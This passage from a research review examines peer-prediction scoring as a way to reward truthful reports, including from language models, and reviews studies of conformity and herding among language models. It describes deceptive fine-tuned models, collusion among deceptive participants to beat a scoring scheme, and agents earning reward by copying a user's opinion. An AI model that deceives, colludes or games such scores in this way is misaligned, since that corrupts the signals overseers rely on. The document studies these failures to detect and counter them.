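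This rewards honesty because people's own experience affects what they expect of others. In the shop example, buyers with faulty copies predict that 38% of buyers will report a fault, while buyers with working copies predict 22%. A buyer with a faulty copy will probably be in the minority, but she expects that minority to be larger than the others predict. If there are very many buyers, she therefore expects to gain 0.13 points by reporting the fault and to lose 0.31 by hiding it.

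The buyers must still have a common prior. Gao and colleagues also note that Prelec's guarantee needs an infinite number of people. Later versions work with small groups. *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* (2016) doubts that students grading one another's work have a commonly known prior, and people who grade unusual work may not have one either.

### Subtracting agreement across questions

A designer who has many similar questions can do without both the known prior and the predictions, as *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) explains. Two people may give the same answer to a question because both examined it, or simply because both say yes a lot. Their agreement across different questions reflects only the second reason, so Dasgupta and Ghosh, in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013), subtract it:

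$$\text{score} = P(\text{agree on the same question}) - P(\text{agree across different questions})$$

Suppose yes and no are equally often the right answer, and each agent has an independent signal that is right 80% of the time. Two honest agents agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. One agent's answer to a question matches the other's answer to a different question half the time. The user in the table below states an opinion with every question, and the opinion is yes half the time.

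| What the agents do | Agreement on the same question | Agreement across questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly, with independent errors | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Always say yes | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Copy the user's stated opinion | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Report honestly, with identical errors | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The subtraction removes the reward for always giving the same answer, but agents can still earn a reward by coordinating on a cue that everyone can see, even if the cue has nothing to do with the truth. Honest agents with accuracy $q$ and independent errors score $2(q-\tfrac12)^2$, so they could match agents who copy the cue only by being right every time or wrong every time.

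Agents that make identical errors earn the same 0.50 without trying to coordinate. They report what they believe and are wrong on a fifth of the questions, but no score based only on their reports could distinguish them from agents that are always right.

Copying can also spread. If the user is right only half the time, honest agents score 0.18 when paired with each other, copiers score 0.50 when paired with each other, and mixed pairs score zero. Copiers therefore score higher than honest agents once they make up more than about 26% of the group. If the user is right 80% of the time, independently of the agents, a copier paired with an honest agent also scores 0.18, so copiers never score lower than honest agents.

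Dasgupta and Ghosh's guarantee covers yes-or-no questions on which every pair of agents has positively correlated signals. Honest reporting then earns a strictly higher score than any other equilibrium, except one that only relabels the answers. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), by Shnayder, Parkes and colleagues, extends the idea to questions with more than two possible answers. Their Correlated Agreement mechanism rewards any pair of answers that tend to occur together, such as "good" from one reviewer and "very good" from another, and subtracts the same score computed on the reviewers' answers to different questions. No equilibrium then scores higher than honest reporting, and strategies that ignore the signal score strictly lower.

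The designer of this mechanism needs to know only which pairs of answers are positively correlated, and can estimate that from many reports. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) adds that honesty is strictly best only if no two answers have the same pattern of positive and negative correlations. If "good" and "very good" have the same pattern, a reviewer loses nothing by swapping them.

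*Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) interprets these scores as rewards for mutual information, a measure of how much one report reveals about another. Distorting a private signal cannot increase mutual information, so lying doesn't raise the expected score. But if every report repeats a user's opinion, each one also reveals the others perfectly, so copying can score well too.

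### Cheap signals and spot checks

Gao and colleagues proved that this weakness is general. Their main example is students who grade one another's essays. A student can read an essay carefully or just glance at its length, formatting and grammar. If all students just glance, their grades agree closely and still vary from essay to essay, so subtracting agreement across essays does not detect the shortcut.

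The proof uses two situations. In one, the teacher wants grades that reflect careful reading, and formatting is irrelevant. In the other, the teacher wants grades that reflect formatting, and careful reading is irrelevant. If the scoring rule depends only on the reports, and the teacher sets it without knowing how the signals are distributed, each signal gets the same reward in both situations. Whichever signal gets the larger reward is therefore irrelevant in one of them. If careful reading also takes effort, there is always a situation in which every student does better by ignoring the essay's quality.

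People do not always reach the equilibrium that pays them more. Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which participants reported honestly and one in which they colluded on uninformative reports.

The most direct reply is to check some reports against a trusted source, such as a teaching assistant's grade or a known answer. A designer could keep peer scores for the rest, but Gao and colleagues show that, for all the general-purpose methods they knew of, a fixed payment for unchecked reports requires no more checking. (For some of these methods, the result also requires a symmetric scoring rule.)

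In the earlier example, suppose that answering honestly takes effort worth 0.03 points, copying the user takes none, and the user is right half the time. When the designer checks answers against a key instead of a peer's answer, an honest agent scores 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 and a copier scores 0. If unchecked answers receive a fixed score, honesty is worth the effort once the designer checks more than 10% of answers. If unchecked answers receive peer scores, the designer must check about 56% before an honest group scores higher than a group of copiers after subtracting effort, because each unchecked answer gives copiers 0.50 points and honest agents only 0.18.

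The checks have to cover the kinds of questions where copying would give a wrong answer. If a developer can check only easy arithmetic, a policy might learn to answer arithmetic honestly and repeat the user's opinion on everything else. If the developer knows about a cue, they can also remove it or give each model a prompt with a different, randomly chosen opinion. Models that copy the opinion would then agree no more often on the same question than on different ones, so they would score 0. This doesn't work for a cue the developer hasn't noticed, or for an error the models share because of how they were trained.

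### Three judges and a determinant

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies a multi-task score to language models. A generator answers questions, and three judge models, each with about 7 billion parameters, decide whether its answers are correct. For each pair of judges, the method counts how often they give each combination of verdicts and puts the four counts in a two-by-two matrix. The determinant of this matrix is the product of the two agreement counts minus the product of the two disagreement counts. To calculate a judge's reward, the method multiplies the determinants from two separate batches of questions for each peer, then adds up these products over all the judge's peers.

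Calculated from shares instead of counts, the determinant is 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09 for the honest agents in the earlier example, 0 for agents who always say yes, and 0.5² = 0.25 for agents who copy the user. Since the reward multiplies two determinants, agents who copy the user get nearly eight times the reward of honest agents. A judge that reliably reports the opposite of its real verdict gets the same reward as an honest one, because the determinant changes sign in both batches. The method keeps judges close to their starting behaviour, which should make such a reversal unlikely.

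The judges adjusted their answer probabilities over ten rounds with their weights fixed. Their majority answer was right on 87.0% of the school science questions in ARC-Challenge, compared with 78.0% for the best alternative method. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 60.0%. On the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, it was right 22.5% of the time, less than the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

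The judges' accuracy also converged. On ARC-Challenge they started at 57%, 60% and 83% and all finished at 85% or 86%, so the two weaker models improved the most. Agreement and accuracy rose together here, probably because the strongest judge was usually right.

A judge's private information is whatever it learned that the others did not. Chen and colleagues assume that the judges' signals are independent given the truth, because the models run separately. But separate models make many of the same mistakes, as the measurements of shared error showed, and two of the three judges are derived from Qwen models. The guarantee also concerns only whether a judge honestly reports its own verdict. If all three judges share a misconception, reporting it honestly earns them a high reward, and the majority vote passes the error on to the generator.

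### Weak experts and deceptive models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt peer prediction to long written answers. They score one model's answer, $A_s$, by how much it helps a third model, the expert, predict another model's answer, $A_t$:

$$\text{score} = \log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t)$$

If all the models share a prior, honesty is an equilibrium that gives every participant at least as high a score as any other equilibrium. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version of this result for models with different priors, provided there are many participants and experts and all their priors come from the same population.

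One experiment tested the peer-prediction score as a training signal. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers first lowered its accuracy. Training it on 120,000 pairs of answers, one high-scoring and one low-scoring, then restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the direct judgements of a 7-billion-parameter model restored less.

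A weak expert can be useful because it can't solve the problem alone and has to rely on the first answer to predict the second. Direct judges performed worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Stronger experts could be worse. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters but −0.16 with one of 7 billion, while a direct judge of 7 billion parameters reached 0.24. The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

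The answers for the training experiment came from four copies of one model, one of them instructed to deceive. The honest copies therefore had little private information beyond the different reasoning they happened to sample. The copies knew things that the much smaller expert did not, but a mistake shared by the honest copies would still have helped the expert predict their answers. In the theorem, as in that of Chen and colleagues, an honest answer is one that the model believes.

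The theorems also cover only models that deceive alone, so they do not guarantee that the method resists collusion. When two or more of four participants were deceptive and Mistral-7B was the expert, deception earned higher scores than honesty. With a weaker expert of 360 million parameters, a participant still did better overall by answering honestly, even when most of the group was deceptive. Qiu and colleagues also tested equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from different families, and the method still worked better with weaker experts. These results suggest that the method does not just reward similarity to the majority.

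### One model as its own group of peers

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, dispense with separate peers. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has one pretrained model label a collection of claims as true or false. It searches for labels that the model can predict from one another and that do not contradict one another:

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled claims}) - \text{number of contradictions}$$

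Here $x_i$ is a claim, $y_i$ is its label, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to predictability. A simple contradiction would be two different answers to the same arithmetic problem, both labeled "true". The search starts with eight random labels, then adds and revises labels one at a time.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on these labels and compared it with a model trained on correct or human labels.

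| Task | Accuracy with ICM's labels | Accuracy with other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |

They also trained a reward model on ICM's labels and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant did about as well on average as one trained with human labels, though the scores came from another Claude model's reward model. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

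Without the check for contradictions, the search on Alpaca almost always ended with the same label for every item, which is equivalent to always saying yes. ICM also did no better than chance when Wen and colleagues used it to judge which of two poems was better and secretly defined "better" as mentioning the sun. Nothing the model had learned about good poems pointed to that definition, and even perfectly coherent labels could not reveal it.

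In ICM, the same model predicts every label, so no label comes from a peer with its own evidence. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that coherence is still a good guide when correct labels are scarce, because a pretrained model is the best practical approximation to the process that produced the data. This argument does not rule out coherent labels that repeat a misconception the model learned from its training text. The TruthfulQA result shows that coherence can favour the truth over many common misconceptions, but does not guarantee that it will.

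Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested the effect of adding a shared cue to the questions. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a statement that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. Most methods for eliciting the model's knowledge lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

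The experiment resembles the example with the copied user, since the character's opinion is visible, easy to follow and unrelated to the truth. Instead of ICM, Canavan and colleagues used a method that repeatedly relabels examples, which needs less compute and had shown similar accuracy in earlier work. The drop shows that such methods can label examples by a stated opinion instead of by correctness, even without other models to imitate.

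### Duels with peers as judges

*SPARTA ALIGNMENT* (Jiang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses peers' opinions as the reward for ten versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each fine-tuned on a different kind of data. Two models answer a prompt, and the other eight score both answers out of ten. Scores from judges with higher reputations count for more. The winning and losing answers become a training pair, and after 1,000 such duels all ten models train on the pairs. This cycle repeats eight times.

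The final model ranked first or tied for first on 10 of 12 tests when compared with the best starting model and four methods that train a model mainly on its own output. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.3%. The average score for following instructions, as judged by Gemini 1.5 Flash, rose from 5.36 to 7.12 out of 10. Jiang, Ding and colleagues used a separate validation set to choose which of the ten models to test on each task, so the selection depended on outside information.

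SPARTA does not guarantee honesty, because nothing rewards a judge for an honest score. A model's reputation rises when it wins duels, whether or not it judges others well. Of the three kinds of signal, this is ranking by an evaluator's opinion, with a panel of peers as the evaluator. If the judges share a preference for confident answers, the models that write them win duels and gain influence over later ones. Reputation correlated only weakly with performance (0.21 on average), but when the researchers kept reputations fixed, GSM8K accuracy was 76.5%, below that of the best starting model.

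Each model's private information is what it learned from its own fine-tuning data. This information seems to matter, since starting with ten different models gave results 18.5% better, averaged over three tasks, than starting with ten copies of one. But all ten share the base model's errors and learn from the same winning answers. Over the eight cycles, a measure of how much their responses differed in meaning fell from 0.178 to 0.142, although a language model's rating of the responses' diversity rose from 6.12 to 6.42.

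## Whether trained models conform to one another in groups

Trained models often receive one another's answers as input, such as when developers have several of them debate a question or review each other's work. By then training is over, so the models no longer receive rewards based on a majority vote or group average. They may still conform to one another. The cause could be their training signals or something else, such as the human text they learned from.

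### Others' answers as evidence, and agreement for its own sake

In 1955, the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two reasons why people conform. Under informational influence, people treat others' answers as evidence about the truth. Under normative influence, they agree with others to gain acceptance or avoid conflict, whatever they believe.

Informational influence can be reasonable. Suppose a model is 80% sure that the answer to a question is yes, and four peers say no. If each peer is independently right 60% of the time, the model should lower its confidence in yes to 44% and switch to no. If the four peers are copies that make the same mistakes, their answers count as about one peer's, and the model should keep answering yes with 73% confidence. A model that switches to agree with four copies of itself may therefore only be overestimating how much evidence their answers provide.

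Nobody has shown that a language model wants acceptance, so normative influence in models has to be defined by observable behavior. The natural definition is that a model agrees more when disagreement has social consequences, even though the evidence is the same.

| Change to the test | If peers' answers serve as evidence | If agreement itself has a pull |
|---|---|---|
| Peers know more about the question | Model follows more | No change |
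| Peers will see or judge the model's vote | No change | Model follows more |
| All peers rely on one source | Model follows less | No change |

Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, made the first two of these changes with six models. Each model played a member of a 20-person meeting voting on whether to display a banana or an apple. The prompt gave it a private preference for one fruit and reported that other members preferred the other. Four models followed the others more often when the ballot showed their names than when it was anonymous. GPT-5.1 did not, but it responded strongly when told that the vote would affect its later evaluation. Five of the six also followed more often when the others had seen the room and knew its wall colour and lighting. Llama 3.1 8B responded to none of the changes.

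The named ballot adds no evidence about fruit, so this is the clearest sign of normative influence in models. But the models were playing a role, and they may have been predicting how a person would vote in public. They also had nothing to lose by giving up a preference that the prompt had assigned to them. Bito and colleagues suggest, from one model's internal activations, that the two kinds of conformity have different mechanisms. But the two prompts contained different added sentences, which would make the activations differ even if the mechanism were the same.

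### Wrong answers from a scripted group

Most experiments follow a design by the psychologist Solomon Asch. In the 1950s, he asked people which of three lines matched a fourth after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Many people repeated the actors' answer.

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, an early benchmark of conformity in models, built from 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. A model answers alone, then answers again after six scripted peers have answered. When the peers were wrong, the largest models of five families got wrong an average of 23.5% of the questions they had answered correctly alone. The figure was 31.3% when the peers had been right in earlier rounds and then gave a wrong answer.

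The highest figure, 47.2%, came when peers who had been wrong before were now right. Weng and colleagues count this as conformity too, but a model that drops a correct answer just after six peers have given it is moving away from the group, which is better evidence of distrust. Larger models were generally steadier. Qwen2 kept 19.6% of its right answers under both kinds of history at 7 billion parameters, and 57.6% at 72 billion.

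*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models to see whether they follow peers' right answers as readily as wrong ones. When four peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, the models abandoned 22.8% of their right answers on MMLU and 71.0% on SimpleQA, which asks for single facts. Some of those right answers were lucky guesses. But four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% of the MMLU answers that the models had kept when one peer was wrong, and therefore probably knew.

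Several results fit informational influence. The wrong peers were slightly more persuasive when they gave a short reason and less persuasive when they expressed certainty. One correct dissenter reduced conformity on MMLU by 7.5 points. Across the 57 MMLU subjects, conformity was lower where accuracy was higher, with a correlation of −0.92.

Instructions to resist the group also made models less likely to accept correct answers from their peers. The strongest published method, which asks the model to reflect, preserved 7.9 more points of right answers when peers were wrong, but lost 15.3 points of corrections when peers were right. A model that had only its own answer and its peers' answers to judge from could become more stubborn without getting better at telling when its peers were right.

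#### Frontier models and near-synonyms

In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model completed ten fill-in-the-blank sentences 100 times each, including one about a plain-looking soup that was surprisingly good. It then chose between candidate words, first alone and then after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all picked its less-preferred word.

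The effect depended on how plausible the group's word was. If the model sometimes wrote the word on its own, one participant raised the word's share of the model's choices by 22 percentage points, and ten raised it by 49. If the model had never written the word, ten participants raised its share by 30 points when its meaning was close to that of the model's favourite word, 24 when it was somewhat close, and 0 when it was far off. Going from five participants to ten made little difference. For words the models sometimes wrote on their own, the effect of ten participants ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

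Rajasekaran and Vasileiou label the first case informational and the others closer to normative, but do not claim that a model feels social pressure. The sizes of the effects cannot distinguish the two. Suppose a unanimous group multiplies the odds of its answer by nine. An answer that starts at 40% rises to 86%, but one that starts at 0.1% rises only to 0.9%. Whether the influence is informational or normative, the same multiplier would produce large shifts between near-synonyms and almost none toward an implausible word. It would also make models conform most on the subjects they know least about.

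How much models conform also depends on who their peers are. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) found that models gave more weight to an answer when the prompt attributed it to human experts than to friends or other language models. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports a similar result from a preprint by Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia. The models in that study judged simple images perfectly when alone but often gave way to a group, and did so more readily when its members were called "scientists" or "judges" than "kids" or "chatbots". These models were probably responding to status as well as evidence, since judges have no special skill at tasks such as comparing the lengths of lines.

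### A music market of language models

In all these experiments, the researchers wrote the peers' answers, but a cascade requires agents whose choices become evidence for those who follow. *Music Lab*, a 2006 experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, created this situation with human participants, who sampled and downloaded unfamiliar songs in parallel online markets. Some markets displayed how often earlier participants had downloaded each song.

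Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the experiment with 13 language models and 48 newly generated songs. Each agent got a persona with an age, a gender, a country and favourite genres. The agent saw the 48 titles, chose four songs, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

For each model, 1,440 agents chose independently in one world. In another sixteen worlds, each with 720 agents, the agents could see how many recommendations each title had so far. Eight of these worlds listed the titles in random order (weak influence), and the other eight listed the most recommended first (strong influence). The agents shared weights, but their personas gave them different tastes, which served as a kind of private signal.

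Visible counts moved every model's recommendations away from the ones it made independently. The KL divergence between the songs' shares of recommendations with and without visible counts was on average about nine times as large for models as for people under weak influence, and four times as large under strong influence. Models without extended reasoning diverged 2.4 and 3.2 times as far as reasoning models under the two levels of influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5's divergence was close to the human figure, while Gemma 3 4B's was more than eight times that figure.

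Part of the gap between models and people may come from the choice of measure. KL divergence grows sharply when a song that almost nobody chose independently becomes popular. A song that rises from 0.1% to 10% of recommendations adds 0.46 to the total, while one that rises from 2% to 10% adds 0.16. Even without visible counts, the models concentrated on fewer songs than people did, which probably left them with more songs near zero. The gap is smaller under a second measure, the average difference in a song's share between parallel worlds, which does not have this problem. By this measure, non-reasoning models were still more than twice as unpredictable as people. Reasoning models were only modestly more unpredictable than people, and three of them were slightly less so under strong influence.

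#### The first thirty agents

Chance differences at the start had lasting effects. Hashemi and colleagues tested whether a song's appeal in the independent world or the choices of the first 30 agents better predicted its later popularity. Early choices were the better predictor in 12 of 13 models under weak influence and in all 13 under strong influence. For people, early choices were the better predictor only under strong influence. The table gives the correlations for strong influence.

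| Population | Popularity and independent appeal | Later choices and the first 30 agents' choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Non-reasoning models, average | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.12 | 0.998 |

In the Gemma worlds, the 690 agents who came after the first 30 barely changed the outcome, even though they had their own tastes and could read the lyrics. This is herding in the full sense, because the later agents had information that the outcome did not reflect. Reasoning models, by contrast, kept songs' popularity closer to their independent appeal than people did.

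To test for self-correction, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half. Among people, the later half matched independent appeal better in 15 of 16 worlds, and under weak influence the rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77. Among the models, the match improved in some worlds and worsened in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. A longer run might still have brought a correction.

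An agent could recommend only the songs it had picked by title, so a good song with a low count got few readers. This was one obstacle to correction. When agents could read twelve songs instead of four, divergence and unpredictability fell, although the main patterns remained.

Hashemi and colleagues describe the human data as a qualitative benchmark, because the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show how people and models differ. People heard the songs, chose how many to sample, and downloaded them for themselves. The agents read lyrics and recommended songs to others, and a song's popularity is a sensible reason to expect that others will like it. The experiment can't distinguish that inference from a pull toward agreement. Popularity appeared in every log of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, which shows that the model attended to the counts but not why they mattered.

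### The same models before and after post-training

Trained models differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which training signal made them conform. Bajaj and Tiganj suggest that preference training rewards cooperative answers and that this generalizes into deference to groups. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) also points to training methods, because conformity in its simulations did not follow capability. Conformity was 64% for GPT-4o-mini, 79% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 92% for Llama 3.3 70B. Neither paper tested its explanation by changing the training.

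The simplest available test compares a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the version its developer later trained as an assistant. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, using models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from four families. In every family, the assistant version conformed less than the base model when its peers unanimously gave a wrong answer. The difference was large for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 and small for Mistral and Qwen2, whose base models conformed little.

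This is evidence against the idea that post-training as a whole makes models follow their peers, but it is weaker evidence about preference training alone. A base model continues whatever text it sees, so after five participants have said "B", it is likely to produce another "B". Learning to answer questions could remove this tendency while preference training added a weaker tendency to agree with the group, and the comparison would show only the net effect.

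Researchers can separate the effects of these steps when a developer publishes a checkpoint after each one. OLMo and Tülu, two open families of models, first go through supervised fine-tuning, which trains them to imitate example answers. They then train directly on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on tasks with checkable results. The second step uses a relative-ranking signal and seems to increase agreement with users. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), sycophantic agreement in OLMo-3-7B more than doubled at that step. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) found the sharpest increase at the same step in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1.

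*The One-Word Census* (2026) compared one-word answers to open questions from 105 models, none of which saw the others' answers. The share of OLMo 3.1's answers that matched the most common answer across models rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after supervised fine-tuning. Later training on preference pairs and on tasks with checkable answers changed little, and in Tülu it moved answers slightly away from the common ones. In these model families, then, answers became alike mainly through imitation during supervised fine-tuning, before training used any ranking signal.

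Neither kind of measurement involves peer influence. But the checkpoints are public, so researchers could give each one the same questions with and without wrong answers from peers and see at which training step conformity changes.

### Why reasoning models herd less

Developers train many reasoning models, including DeepSeek's R1, with group-relative rewards on questions that have an answer key. In the music markets, these models herded less than others, which is evidence against the idea that comparison with a group teaches a model to follow groups. This result would be expected if an outside scorer gives no credit for resembling other answers, but it does not establish that this training protects a model from herding.

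Hashemi and colleagues sorted the models by whether they ran with reasoning, not by how they were trained. A model that ran without reasoning may have learned from the same kind of reward as one that ran with it. The reasoning models were also more capable, averaging 32 on a general index of ability, compared with 11 for the rest. Across all 13 models, those with higher scores tended to diverge less (a rank correlation of −0.85 under strong influence).

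Individual models at similar scores give a mixed picture. The table again shows the correlation between popularity and independent appeal under strong influence.

| Model | Ran with reasoning? | Ability score | Correlation with appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 19 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 nano | Yes | 19 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | No | 21 | 0.32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 24 | 0.67 |

The two DeepSeek models suggest that reasoning helps, while Claude Haiku did best without it.

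More capable models sometimes conform more. Dolan describes experiments by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia in which 50 copies of a model each held one of two arbitrary letters and repeatedly chose again after seeing everyone's current choice. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus always reached full agreement, and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. The strongest models could maintain a consensus in groups of more than a thousand. Neither letter was better, so following the majority was a good way to coordinate and did not require any model to ignore evidence. Capable models that conform in this setting may still resist the group on questions that have a correct answer.

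Step-by-step reasoning can also change conformity without any change in training. Hussain and Nielbo had the same models reason this way before answering. On MMLU subjects where a model could work out the answer, reasoning raised the rate at which it kept right answers against wrong peers by 7.2 points, and the rate at which it accepted corrections from right peers by 9.6 points. On SimpleQA and a set of hard science questions, reasoning improved one rate but worsened the other. The benefit came from a derivation that the model could check against its peers' answer. Nobody can derive which song is best, so this mechanism does not readily explain the music results.

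#### Training with and without peers in the prompt

*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest thing to a direct test. Song and colleagues further trained five finished assistants, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using GRPO and mostly rewarding correct answers. In some versions the training prompts contained only the question, while in others they also contained answers from simulated peers, who were sometimes wrong. They then measured how much accuracy each model lost when peers answered first. The table shows the loss on 334 logic questions for four of the models, with reward for correctness and ordinary reasoning.

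| Model | Before this training | After GRPO without peers | After GRPO with peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.6 points | 17.4 points | 12.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.5 points | 18.3 points | 2.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.3 points | 13.5 points | 4.2 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0 points | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

Training on an answer key without peers increased the accuracy that all four models lost when they answered in a group, partly because they had more right answers to lose. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 59% to 84% when it answered alone and from 51% to 65% with peers present, so its drop in a group grew from 8 to 19 percentage points. If this kind of training made reasoning models resistant to herding, one would expect the drop to shrink.

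All four models lost less accuracy when their training prompts included peers. The reward and the group-relative formula were the same, so the difference must come from the prompts. During training, samples that copied a wrong peer scored below those that did not, and the update made copying less likely. Across all five models and four kinds of task, the versions trained with peers lost an average of 7.3% of their accuracy, about the same as the original models' 7.7%.

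Including peers in the training prompts was not enough by itself. Song and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to imitate correct answers to prompts that included peers, and those versions lost 15.8%. These versions had learned to state an answer in a fixed form, whereas GRPO had trained the others to reason first, so this comparison again does not separate the effect of the training signal from the effect of reasoning before answering.
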